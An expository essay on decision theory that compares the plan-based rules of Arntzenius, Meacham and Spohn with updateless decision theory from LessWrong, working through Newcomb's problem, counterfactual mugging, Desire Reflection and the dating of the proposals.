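# Choosing whole plans: the decision rules of Arntzenius, Meacham and Spohn compared with updateless decision theory

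## Acts, plans and two ways of computing expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure what her choices will lead to. Under its standard rule, she weighs each act open to her now by how good and how probable its possible outcomes are, then performs the act that ranks highest. Between 2007 and 2012 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn each proposed a revision, because in certain cases agents who follow this rule can foresee that they will do badly or regret what they chose. A related proposal, updateless decision theory, appeared on the web forum LessWrong in 2009. It has the agent choose a whole plan of action rather than a single act. Meacham's rule is nearly the same, Spohn reached some of the same verdicts by different reasoning, and Arntzenius opposed its central idea. All these proposals respond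 to two older theories, which agree about most everyday choices but disagree about a puzzle involving two boxes of money.

### Credence, utility and the two formulas

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values a possibility. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) calculates an act's expected utility by multiplying each possibility's utility by the agent's credence in it on the supposition that she performs the act, then adding the results. He deliberately leaves "on the supposition" open because the two theories differ only in how they interpret it.

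One way to fill it in uses conditional probability. The credence in a state S conditional on an act A is the credence that both hold, divided by the credence in A. An agent also uses conditional probability when she *updates*, which means replacing her credences with those conditional on what she has just learned. For example, someone who gives credence 1/52 to a face-down card being the ace of spades moves to 1/26 when she learns that the card is black.

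*Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by the expected utility conditional on performing them. If the states S₁, S₂ and so on cover every way the world might be, without overlap, then

$$EU_{e}(A) = \sum_i cr(S_i \mid A)\; u(A \wedge S_i)$$

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student to show why the probabilities have to vary with the act. She reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, and that in both cases an evening without studying is more fun, so she should not study. Her mistake is to treat her chance of passing as the same whether or not she studies. Suppose she is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and 20 percent confident if she does not, with utilities of 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1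 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

Studying makes passing more likely, so here evidence and influence go together. They can come apart. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* there is a simple example: if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no effect on the second. *Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they can be expected to bring about, and evidence of this idle sort carries no weight in it. David Lewis's version of the formula is

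$$EU_{c}(A) = \sum_i cr(K_i)\; u(A \wedge K_i)$$

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She cannot influence which K is true, so the sum uses her unconditional credence in each. One alternative formulation, from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), uses the probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do A, then S would obtain". The formulations agree wherever their background assumptions hold, and they agree about the puzzle that follows.

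### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks the reader to imagine a being who has often predicted people's choices and, so far as anyone knows, has never got one wrong. The arithmetic is easier with a predictor who sometimes errs, say one who is 99 percent accurate whichever choice the agent makes.

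The agent faces a transparent box with 1,000 dollars in it and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday the predictor put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this. For simplicity, her utility equals the number of dollars she gets.

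| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An evidentialist uses the probability of the million conditional on each act. If she takes one box, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it, and the expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000. If she takes both, it is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. So she takes one box. With these sums, she would do the same for any predictor accuracy above 50.05 percent.

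A causalist points out that the million is already in the box or already absent, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Her credence p that it is there is therefore the same in both calculations. One-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000p, and two-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 for every value of p, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison.

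*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the causalist's argument with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and will signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so you know her advice before she gives it. An evidentialist who takes one box therefore knowingly goes against the advice a fully informed well-wisher would give. The evidentialist can answer that people who follow such advice nearly always get only a thousand dollars.

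Some defenders of evidential decision theory reject the calculation that gives 990,000. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the evidence about the prediction that her choice would otherwise supply. Taking one box would then be no further sign of a million, so even an evidentialist should take both. Critics reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that real agents may lack this self-knowledge and that a theory of rational choice should cover them too. Meacham keeps to the usual reading, on which evidentialists take one box. Philosophers still disagree about how many boxes to take. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 percent of the 1,071 respondents included for this question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31 percent accepted or leaned towards one, and 31 percent gave some other answer.

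### When both boxes are transparent

Evidentialists do not always end up with the money, as Gibbard and Harper showed with a variant of the problem. The only difference is that both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what they contain before she chooses.

Suppose she sees the million. After updating on this, she is certain that it is there, whichever act she supposes she performs. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,001,000. If she sees an empty box instead, taking one box is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1,000. The conditional probabilities that favoured one-boxing in the original problem are now all 1 or 0, so the evidential formula gives the same answer as the causal one. Evidentialists and causalists therefore take both boxes whatever they see, and because the predictor knows this about them, he has usually left the million out.

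Before she looks, the same agent can ask which *plan* would be best, where a plan is a function that assigns an act to every decision situation she might face. Meacham calls this a "comprehensive strategy", and writers on updateless decision theory call it a "policy". In this example there are only two situations, a full box and an empty one, so she has four plans.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected utility conditional on the plan |
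|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | ruled out |

The top two figures come from the same calculation as in the original problem. An agent who always takes one box finds the million there 99 times in 100, while one who always takes both finds it once in 100. Meacham adds an assumption for each of the mixed plans. An agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million and one on seeing nothing makes every prediction false, so Meacham bars such agents from the game. An agent who would do the opposite makes every prediction true, so the predictor is free to fill the box or leave it empty. Meacham assumes that he is stingy and leaves it empty.

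So the best plan is to take one box whatever the agent sees, even though that act is worse by 1,000 dollars in each of the two situations. The two evaluations differ because they use different credences. When the agent judges plans beforehand, her credence that the box is full depends on which plan she supposes herself to have, and this dependence favours the one-box plan by nearly a million dollars. When she judges acts after looking, she already knows whether the box is full, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. One time in 100 the predictor gets it wrong, and an agent who sticks to the plan takes only a box that she can see is empty and forgoes 1,000 dollars.

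These figures are *conditional* expected utilities, and causal ones can rank the plans differently. If the agent could settle on a plan before the predictor studied her, her doing so might influence what he did, and a causalist would then also see the point of being a one-boxer. But Meacham considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes his prediction before the agent is born, so no plan of hers could affect it. Judged causally, "always take both" then beats "always take one" by the usual 1,000, in the transparent version as well. Moving from acts to plans therefore does not by itself settle the disagreement between the two theories.

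For an evidentialist, though, the gap between the best plan and the best act can be measured in dollars. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells describes a case in which the agent may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. An evidentialist knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box, which is evidence that it contains a million dollars. She would therefore pay to protect her plan from her own later choice. Wells calculates that she would pay up to 799,000 dollars if the predictor is 90 percent reliable and up to 979,000 dollars if it is 99 percent reliable.

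Many decision theorists would say that this is unfortunate but does not change the standard of rational choice. An agent can perform an act at will, but not a plan, because she carries out a plan only by making each choice in it when the time comes. On the common view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia, rationality therefore applies first to single choices, and a sequence of choices is rational if every choice in it is. A causalist can even grant that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box, as one might prepare for any odd situation, and still insist that one-boxing is irrational when the moment arrives.

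### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In the original Newcomb problem, one-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Both sides expect one-boxers to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. If the followers of one theory predictably do better than the followers of another, that seems to be a reason to prefer the first theory.

The standard answer, given by Gibbard and Harper, is that if someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards the irrationality he predicts, irrational people will get rich. Lewis endorses this in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, since there was no million to be had by the time they chose: "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Wells replaces the predictor with an observer who puts the million in the box for anyone he judges to have blue eyes.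 If blue-eyed people happened to one-box and green-eyed people to two-box, the one-boxers would be far richer, but nobody would credit their decision-making, because they had better opportunities and gave up a thousand dollars each time.

The comparison with eye colour persuades only those who already think that the agent's choice is as irrelevant to the million as her eye colour is, which one-boxers deny. An agent who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the box from her choice, and Wells notes that an evidentialist would take both boxes in that case. Lewis acknowledged the limits of the reply, concluding that the dispute was a standoff and arguing that it had to be. Suppose the predictor announces, believably, that he will reward whichever choice is irrational by the *evidential* standard. His announcement makes that choice excellent news, so it becomes the rational one by that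 standard, and the story is contradictory. Evidentialists can therefore still deny that anyone could reward irrationality in this way, except by surprise.

Lewis's argument uses the agent's credences at the time of deliberation. In the transparent version, evidentialists have already seen the boxes by then, so they expect no reward for leaving the thousand behind. An hour earlier, they knew that people who leave it behind mostly find a million, and that they themselves would not be among those people. Meacham thinks the taunt has force because the followers of a rule can expect ahead of time to end up richer by choosing one way, yet choose the other way when the time comes. This is true of evidentialists in the transparent version, so they are open to the same taunt that they aim at causalists.

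Wells takes this as a reason to ignore the taunt. He calls a person who looks into the box and still takes only one "insane", and attributes her wealth to the opportunities she was lucky enough to get. But it could also be a sign that both theories make the same mistake of letting the agent re-evaluate each act with whatever credences she has when she comes to it. Arntzenius, Meacham, Spohn and the proponents of updateless decision theory disagree about what an agent should do when the best plan is to leave the thousand dollars but the best act is to take it.

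## Updateless decision theory and the dates of the proposals

An agent who follows updateless decision theory keeps to the plan that looked best before she learned anything, even if what she has since learned makes a different act look better. The theory took shape in posts and comments on LessWrong in 2009 and early 2010. Its most disputed advice is that the agent should hand over 100 dollars in a case where she is certain to get nothing for it.

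### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines Omega, a being who is completely honest and can work out what people would do in situations they never face. Omega tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have given her 10,000 dollars if and only if she would hand over 100 dollars on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the 100 dollars. She will never see Omega again.

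| Plan | On heads | On tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, the plan to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. After tails, paying costs 100 dollars and gains nothing. This conflict can arise even if Omega is fallible. If Omega predicts payers and refusers equally well, paying is the better plan as long as Omega is right more than 50.5 percent of the time.

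If the agent had known about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars to a third party unless she paid Omega. Paying would then have been cheaper than refusing, even after tails. Nesov rules this out by having her first hear of the game after the coin has landed.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent who leaves the thousand dollars behind usually has a million in front of her. An agent who pays Omega in counterfactual mugging gets nothing, because her plan would have earned money only if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it landed tails. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that she should refuse under both causal and evidential decision theory. Her payment cannot cause the reward, and once she has updated on tails, it is no longer evidence of a reward either. The case therefore depends on whether she should update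 at all, and hardly on the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

In the comments beneath Nesov's post, one defender of paying asks the reader to imagine that the coin landed heads and Omega gives you nothing because it predicted that you would have refused to pay on tails. The defender says you would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and the only way to be that sort of person is to pay when asked. A critic answers that this treats heads and tails as equally likely, when the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. Both calculate the expected payoff correctly, but they disagree about which credences to use.

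Another comment introduces a rival being, No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and her credence that it will be No-mega is p. With Nesov's figures, the plan to pay Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and the plan to refuse is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent who does not update has to keep using this p even when Omega is standing in front of her. Defenders of paying can reasonably say that nobody has reason to expect No-mega, but this answer relies on how probable the agent found various strange encounters before she had any of them.

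### A plan, old credences and a computation

Updateless decision theory combines three ideas, and a person could accept any of them without the others:

- What the agent chooses is a plan.
- She judges plans by credences that she has not updated on her observations.
- She treats her choice as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere, for instance inside a predictor.

The idea about computation is the least familiar of these. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that are both working out 123 × 456. Both displays depend on the answer to the same multiplication, so someone who sees 56,088 on Mars can conclude at once that the calculator on Venus shows it too, though no signal has passed between them. If a predictor works out what an agent will do by running the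 same computation as she does, her choice and his prediction are related in the same way. Yudkowsky therefore advises her to choose as though she controlled the output of the computation wherever it runs. This favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and it does not require her choice to affect the past.

Wei Dai built a decision rule on this idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI, or more precisely its decision algorithm S. S receives an input X, which encodes all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X gets Y back. So does any program that calls a different subroutine logically guaranteed to give the same output.

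Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, with S running somewhere inside it. The AI may not know which program the universe is, so he gives it a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be complete histories of how these programs run. For each possible output Y, the AI forms a probability distribution P_Y over the combined histories, and it returns the output with the highest value of

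$$\sum P_Y(\langle E_1, E_2, \dots\rangle)\; U(\langle E_1, E_2, \dots\rangle)$$

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with 100 dollars. (He swapped heads and tails, but the figures here follow Nesov's version.) If S returns "pay" on tails, the AI ends up with nothing on tails. On heads, Omega's simulation of S also returns "pay", so the AI ends up with 10,100 dollars. The average is 5,050 dollars. If S returns "refuse", the AI has 100 dollars either way, so paying is better by 4,950 dollars on average, as in Nesov's calculation.

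The AI never updates during this procedure. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it learns only which input it is responding to, and it keeps the heads history in the sum.

An updateless agent can still learn from evidence, as Dai shows with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. If the first ball is red, its best second prediction is 4/9, the same as an updating agent's, because a prediction made after a red ball affects the score only in the orders of drawing that begin with red. The AI still counts the other orders, but their contribution is the same whatever it predicts after a red ball. Updating changes the verdict only when the agent's response to an observation affects possibilities where she never makes that observation,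 which happens when Omega predicts her response but not when balls are drawn from an ordinary urn.

Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* has the same idea about computation, but its agents do update on what they observe. Someone who follows it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. According to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, she keeps her 100 dollars in counterfactual mugging, but the LessWrong Wiki calls the theory's verdict there undefined. Yudkowsky wrote that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of his open problems with their updateless theory.

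The idea about computation leaves the old dispute between causalists and evidentialists partly open. To compare two outputs, the agent has to suppose that a computation returns something it may not in fact return, and it can do this in more than one way. Yudkowsky draws a causal graph in which the computation's output is a variable, then sets that variable directly and traces the effects. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares's recollection that Dai was hoping for something closer to evidential conditioning, applied to the agent's uncertainty about logic.

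### What the 2010 correction changed

In Dai's first version, the AI receives one input and picks one output for it, rather than choosing a plan. Dai found a fault in this and fixed it in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, a post of 19 February 2010.

His example involves two copies of one agent, numbered 1 and 2, each of which learns its own number. Each chooses option A or option B without communicating, and each gets 10 dollars if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Under the first version, copy 1 asks what would follow if S returned A on input 1. That depends on what S returns on input 2, and copy 1 has no reason to expect one answer over the other. Both options therefore look equally good to copy 1, and the same is true for copy 2. If the algorithm breaks ties by taking the first option, both copies choose A and get nothing.

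The corrected version evaluates whole functions from inputs to outputs, which are plans in the sense of the previous section. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it formally. For every function f from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\; U(E)$$

where M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the algorithm implements f. It picks the best function, f\*, and only then looks at its input X and returns f\*(X). In the game with two copies there are four functions. Two of them give both copies the same option and earn nothing, and the other two earn 10 dollars for each copy. Both copies go through the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, so they settle on one function, say "A on 1, B on 2". Each then applies it to its own number.

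Some participants in the discussion replied that the first version could handle this case too. If the AI's "mathematical intuition", Dai's name for the subroutine that supplies P_Y, happened to predict that copy 2 would choose B, then copy 1 would choose A. But someone would have to build in the right prediction, and nobody had said where it would come from. The correction removes the need for that prediction here. The correction makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, because only one input calls for a decision.

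### Dai's later doubts

Dai admitted from the beginning that the theory had large gaps. The rule assumes a mathematical intuition that can estimate what follows from each output, and he called this an open problem. A second open problem was how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. By 2023 he was no longer sure that the theory was on the right track, and he thought it had raised more puzzles in decision theory than it had settled.

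One of these puzzles concerns *indexical values*, which means caring about what happens to oneself in particular and not only about how the world as a whole goes. The utility function in Dai's formula applies to complete histories, so it cannot represent the fact that "I am the one who saw tails". An agent who cares about that fact has a reason to keep her 100 dollars. Dai has acknowledged that he left such values out without quite intending to, and that he does not see how to include them without losing the advantages of not updating. He is unsure whether they are justified. Humans do seem to have them, which may explain why so many people find the advice to pay bizarre.

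A further puzzle concerns groups of agents in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A comment on Yudkowsky's post works through a version in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Two programs already run timeless decision theory, and a person submits a third. None of the programs can tell which of the others it is playing against.

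Suppose she submits a causal program, which always defects. For a timeless program, whose twin will do whatever it does, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and defecting has a payoff of 1. The timeless program therefore cooperates, and the causal newcomer gets 6. A timeless newcomer would have got only 5, so the "why ain'cha rich?" argument favours causal decision theory in this case.

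Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed success only for games in which an agent's payoff depends on her decision, regardless of the algorithm that produced it. He also wondered whether the timeless programs should defect against anyone who submits a causal program, to remove the incentive to submit one. In 2023, Dai still considered this kind of case an unsolved problem, for updateless agents as well.

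### The dates

Nesov's post was online by 20 March 2009, when another LessWrong post linked to it. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates Dai's first statement of his rule to 13 August 2009.

Arntzenius's proposal was earlier than either. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) announced a new decision theory to replace both causal and evidential decision theory. He deposited the preprint in a public archive on 9 February 2007, and *Erkenntnis* published the article in 2008. The deposit shows that he had his own theory two years before the LessWrong posts, though the preprint may not have contained every case and argument in the published article.

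The evidence about Meacham and Spohn comes largely from the Second Formal Epistemology Festival, a meeting on causal decision theory and scoring rules held in Ann Arbor from 29 to 31 May 2009. A University of Michigan web folder for the meeting contains drafts by both. Meacham was scheduled to present "Binding and Its Consequences" on the Saturday afternoon, and Spohn "How Causal Decision Theorists Can One-Box and Why They Should" on the Sunday (University of Michigan, *Second Formal Epistemology Festival*, 2009).

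The copy of Meacham's paper in the folder is dated 20 May 2009 and already contains the formula of cohesive decision theory, which he then called "committal". Under this rule, an agent performs the act assigned by the plan that is best by the agent's initial credences and utilities. The draft also has his variant for agents who are unsure what their initial credences were. Meacham had therefore combined whole plans with pre-evidence credences 85 days before Dai's first post, and nine months before Dai's correction added the choice of a whole plan to the updateless rule. Before that correction, a LessWrong comment on Dai's August post had also suggested that an AI should act on the table of responses its creator would have drawn up in advance for every possible input.

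The dating of Spohn's proposal depends more on his own word. In a note to the draft of *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* in the Michigan folder, he writes that he presented a first version in April 2003, at a conference for the philosopher Karel Lambert's 75th birthday. The draft must be several years later, since it cites a work from 2009. The note is good evidence that he was defending one-boxing by 2003, but it does not show how much of the later formal apparatus he had by then.

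### What the dates say about independence

Arntzenius cannot have taken his theory from posts that appeared two years after his preprint. If Spohn's note is right, he cannot have taken his main thesis from them either. Meacham's case is less certain, because Nesov's post had been online for two months when Meacham dated his draft.

Nothing in the draft suggests that Meacham had seen it. He cites no LessWrong post and does not discuss counterfactual mugging. He starts from a 2004 article by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne about agents who cannot bind themselves, and he takes the transparent boxes from Gibbard and Harper. He may also have had a version of the paper before Nesov posted. The *CFP for Second Formal Epistemology Festival* (2009), a call for papers dated 13 February, does not list him among the confirmed participants, and ILLC's *2nd Formal Epistemology Festival* (2009)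 gives 22 March as the submission deadline. If he answered the call, he had probably written something no later than a few days after Nesov's post. This is an inference, and a March submission need not have contained the formula.

At least two of the philosophers did not work independently of each other. Meacham discusses Arntzenius's 2008 article and thanks him for comments. Spohn cites neither of them, but he and Meacham were on the same programme in Ann Arbor before either published his final version, Meacham in 2010 and Spohn in 2012. Their drafts are therefore better evidence than the published articles of what each had found alone.

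There is weaker evidence on whether the philosophers influenced Dai. He describes his theory as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with a few of his own, and he cites no philosopher. But forum posts do not need reference lists, so the lack of citations is weak evidence about what he had read, and he could also have picked up ideas from a conversation or a half-remembered talk.

Shared reading could also account for some of the resemblance. Yudkowsky recommends Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs and *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation*, a 1985 collection on Newcomb's problem, as background. Spohn cites both, and Meacham cites Gibbard and Harper's paper from the same collection. The idea of sticking to a plan because it was best in advance is older than the rules compared here. Meacham says that Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen proposed similar rules between 1987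 and 1994.

A commenter on Nesov's post says that a philosopher called Korff independently came up with counterfactual mugging and explored an algorithmic version of the remedy. The commenter cites a 2007 report on Korff's ideas by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. Easwaran gave a talk in Ann Arbor the day before Meacham's, so at least one speaker there had known of related ideas since before LessWrong existed.

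## Arntzenius: decisions one will not foreseeably regret

When the best plan and the best act differ, Arntzenius favors the act. He thinks an agent who can foresee that she will turn against an option after getting new information should stop preferring it beforehand. An updateless agent instead keeps the ranking she had before the information came in. Arntzenius takes his motto from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien" and holds that a rational person cannot foresee her own regret. He uses this principle first against evidential decision theory and then, with a different example, against causal decision theory, before proposing a modified causal theory. The abstract he filed with a revised preprint in May 2007 already includes all these steps.

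### Reflection for beliefs and for desires

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had proposed a principle about belief that serves as the model. *Belief Reflection* requires a rational person's credence in X at one time to equal the credence she then expects to have at any later time:

$$Cr_{t_1}(X) = E_{t_1}\big(Cr_{t_2}(X)\big)$$

Here E is an average over her possible later credences, each weighted by how probable she now finds it. Suppose she is about to learn the colour of a face-down card. Her credence that it is the ace of spades is equally likely to rise to 1/26 or drop to 0. The average is 1/52, which is her credence now.

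*Desire Reflection* replaces credence with desirability, a number for how strongly she desires X, all things considered:

$$Des_{t_1}(X) = E_{t_1}\big(Des_{t_2}(X)\big)$$

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can compare the strength of desires across times, so Arntzenius asks only that the equation hold under at least one permissible way of assigning the numbers. He also allows tastes to change, so someone may like bananas better today and know that she will like oranges better tomorrow. But she may not prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that lunch.

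Arntzenius supports the principle with the example of a customer who gets orange juice from a stand every morning. Today she would pay 10 cents to change her order for two days from now to coffee, and she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change it back. The merchant can collect 20 cents from her for the juice she was getting anyway. Arntzenius grants that she might foresee this and refuse the first trade, but he still finds something deeply worrying about her desires, just as he would if she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

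Arntzenius's case against evidential decision theory relies only on *Weak Desire Reflection*, which requires that updating on evidence not by itself produce a violation of the full principle. To defend it, he imagines a friend who starts with your credences and utilities and then learns something more. She isn't allowed to tell you what she learned, only to advise you how to act. Arntzenius says you should surely follow her advice. Your future self, if she differs from you only in having learned more, is such a friend, so your present desires should match what you expect hers to be.

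An evidentialist who takes one box in Newcomb's problem already rejects advice of this kind, since the friend who helped to fill the boxes would tell her to take both. An updateless agent rejects it too when she pays Omega, since a friend who had seen the coin land tails would tell her not to. So the argument will mostly persuade people who already think one should follow a better-informed adviser.

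### Mary looks into the boxes

In Arntzenius's version of Newcomb's problem, Mary chooses between taking only box A and taking both A and B. The predictor has put either 10 dollars or nothing in A, and B contains 1 dollar. She thinks he is 90 percent reliable whichever she chooses, and her utility equals the number of dollars she gets. By the evidential formula, taking only A is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.

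Now suppose that she types her choice into a computer and the game-master will not read it for another hour. In the meantime she sees what is in the boxes. She does not fully trust her memory of what she typed, so she gives neither choice a credence of 0.

| | Take A only | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Before she looks | 9 | 2 |
| After she sees that A is empty | 0 | 1 |
| After she sees 10 dollars in A | 10 | 11 |

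She now ranks A higher by 7, but she knows that whatever she sees, she will then rank taking both higher by 1. In between she only updates on evidence, so she violates Weak Desire Reflection.

The source of the violation is a difference in weights. Let I₁, I₂ and so on be the things she might learn. Her present credence in an outcome O conditional on an act A, and the conditional credence she expects to have later, are

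$$Cr(O \mid A) = \sum_k Cr(I_k \mid A)\, Cr(O \mid A \wedge I_k)$$

$$E\big(Cr'(O \mid A)\big) = \sum_k Cr(I_k)\, Cr(O \mid A \wedge I_k)$$

An option's present value and its expected later value are equal when Mary's act is no evidence about what she will learn, but in Newcomb's problem it is strong evidence. If she thinks she is equally likely to have typed either choice, her credence that A contains 10 dollars is 0.5. She then expects the later value of taking A to be 5 and the later value of taking both to be 6, although their present values are 9 and 2.

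One might object that an act Mary has already performed can't sensibly be assigned an expected utility. Arntzenius answers that she still has credences and utilities, so the usual formula still yields numbers, even if one prefers to read them as measuring how welcome the news of each choice would be. He adds that one can build similar cases in which the information arrives before the act. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is one such case.

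### Why causal decision theory satisfies the weak principle

Arntzenius calls Lewis's dependency hypotheses "causal situations", and he spells out the possible outcomes O in Lewis's formula:

$$CU(A) = \sum_K Cr(K) \sum_j Cr(O_j \mid A \wedge K)\, U(O_j)$$

Mary's case has two causal situations, one in which box A is empty and one in which it contains 10 dollars. If p is her credence in the second, taking A has a causal utility of 10p and taking both boxes has a causal utility of 10p + 1. Looking into the box will move p to 0 or 1. But by Belief Reflection, the average of her possible later values of p equals her present p, so the average later causal utilities also equal the present ones. If p is now 0.5, the present utilities and the later averages are both 5 for taking A and 6 for taking both.

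The same reasoning works whenever a causal situation and an act together fix the outcome. The inner sum is then a constant, so information can change only Mary's credences about which causal situation she is in, and those changes average out. In a world governed by chance, a causal situation and an act may fix only the probabilities of the outcomes. Arntzenius shows that the reasoning still works if the agent knows those chances, matches her credences to them and learns only facts about the world before she acts. A causal theorist who wants to satisfy the principle therefore has a reason to describe causal situations in fine detail.

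It is less clear whether anyone should want to satisfy Desire Reflection. Wolfgang Schwarz (2008), in *Desire Reflection*, constructs a violation that involves no predictor. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for 1 dollar, which gives her an even chance of winning 1,000 dollars. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. Buying is worth 499 dollars and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she should clearly buy. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. If she won, not having bought a ticket would be worth 1,000 dollars to her, and having bought one would be worth 999. If she lost, not having bought would be worth 0 and having bought would be worth −1. Either way she will hope that she did not buy, and she knows this from the start.

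Schwarz concludes that the violation is perfectly rational and that the principle is false, though he says he had not read Arntzenius's article very carefully. He proposes instead that, on the supposition that X will later have a desirability of x, X should have a desirability of x now. Mary meets this condition in the lottery, because "I don't buy a ticket, and I will later value that at 1,000" describes the case in which she wins for free, which is worth 1,000 to her today.

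A causal theorist can accept the lottery case without giving up Weak Desire Reflection. If Mary learns that she won, and is fairly sure that she bought a ticket, she can also be fairly sure that she would have won nothing without it. If she judges the purchase by what it caused, she will be glad of it if she won and sorry if she lost, and the average of the two favours buying. She can foresee regret for certain only if she judges her past choices by how good the news of them would be. So the lottery does not refute the principle for causalists, but it does weaken the objection to evidentialism based on that principle, because the same objection would count against evidentialists for making a purchase that everybody would make.

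### The baseball bets

Arntzenius's second argument against evidential decision theory answers the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" with a case where it is the evidentialists who end up poor. The Yankees are to play the Red Sox and have a 90 percent chance of winning. A bettor must take one of two bets.

| | Yankees win (0.9) | Red Sox win (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | 1 | −2 | 0.70 |
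| Bet on the Red Sox | −1 | 2 | −0.70 |

The Yankees bet is better. But suppose the bettor divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" and gives each an unconditional credence. If he wins, the Red Sox bet pays 2 and the Yankees bet pays 1. If he loses, the Red Sox bet costs 1 and the Yankees bet costs 2. The Red Sox bet now looks better by 1 whatever his credences are. He has made the same mistake as the student who decided not to study, by ignoring that his chance of winning depends on which team he backs.

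Arntzenius concludes that causal theorists should normally choose causal situations that they expect to be uncorrelated with their acts. Newcomb's problem is an exception, because the contents of the box are correlated with people's choices. He still uses the contents as the causal situations there because he thinks that avoiding the correlation would violate Weak Desire Reflection. His advice about how to divide up the possibilities therefore depends on a principle that his opponents reject.

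Next he adds a perfect predictor, who tells Mary before each bet whether she will win it or lose it. If the predictor says she will win, she gets 1 conditional on backing the Yankees and 2 conditional on backing the Red Sox. If the predictor says she will lose, she gets −2 and −1 respectively. As an evidentialist, Mary therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and over many games she loses an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70 a game. A causal theorist who takes "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win" as his causal situations ignores the announcement, always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 0.70 a game. Mary can work out both results in advance. Meacham later uses the same bets to argue about the value of binding oneself.

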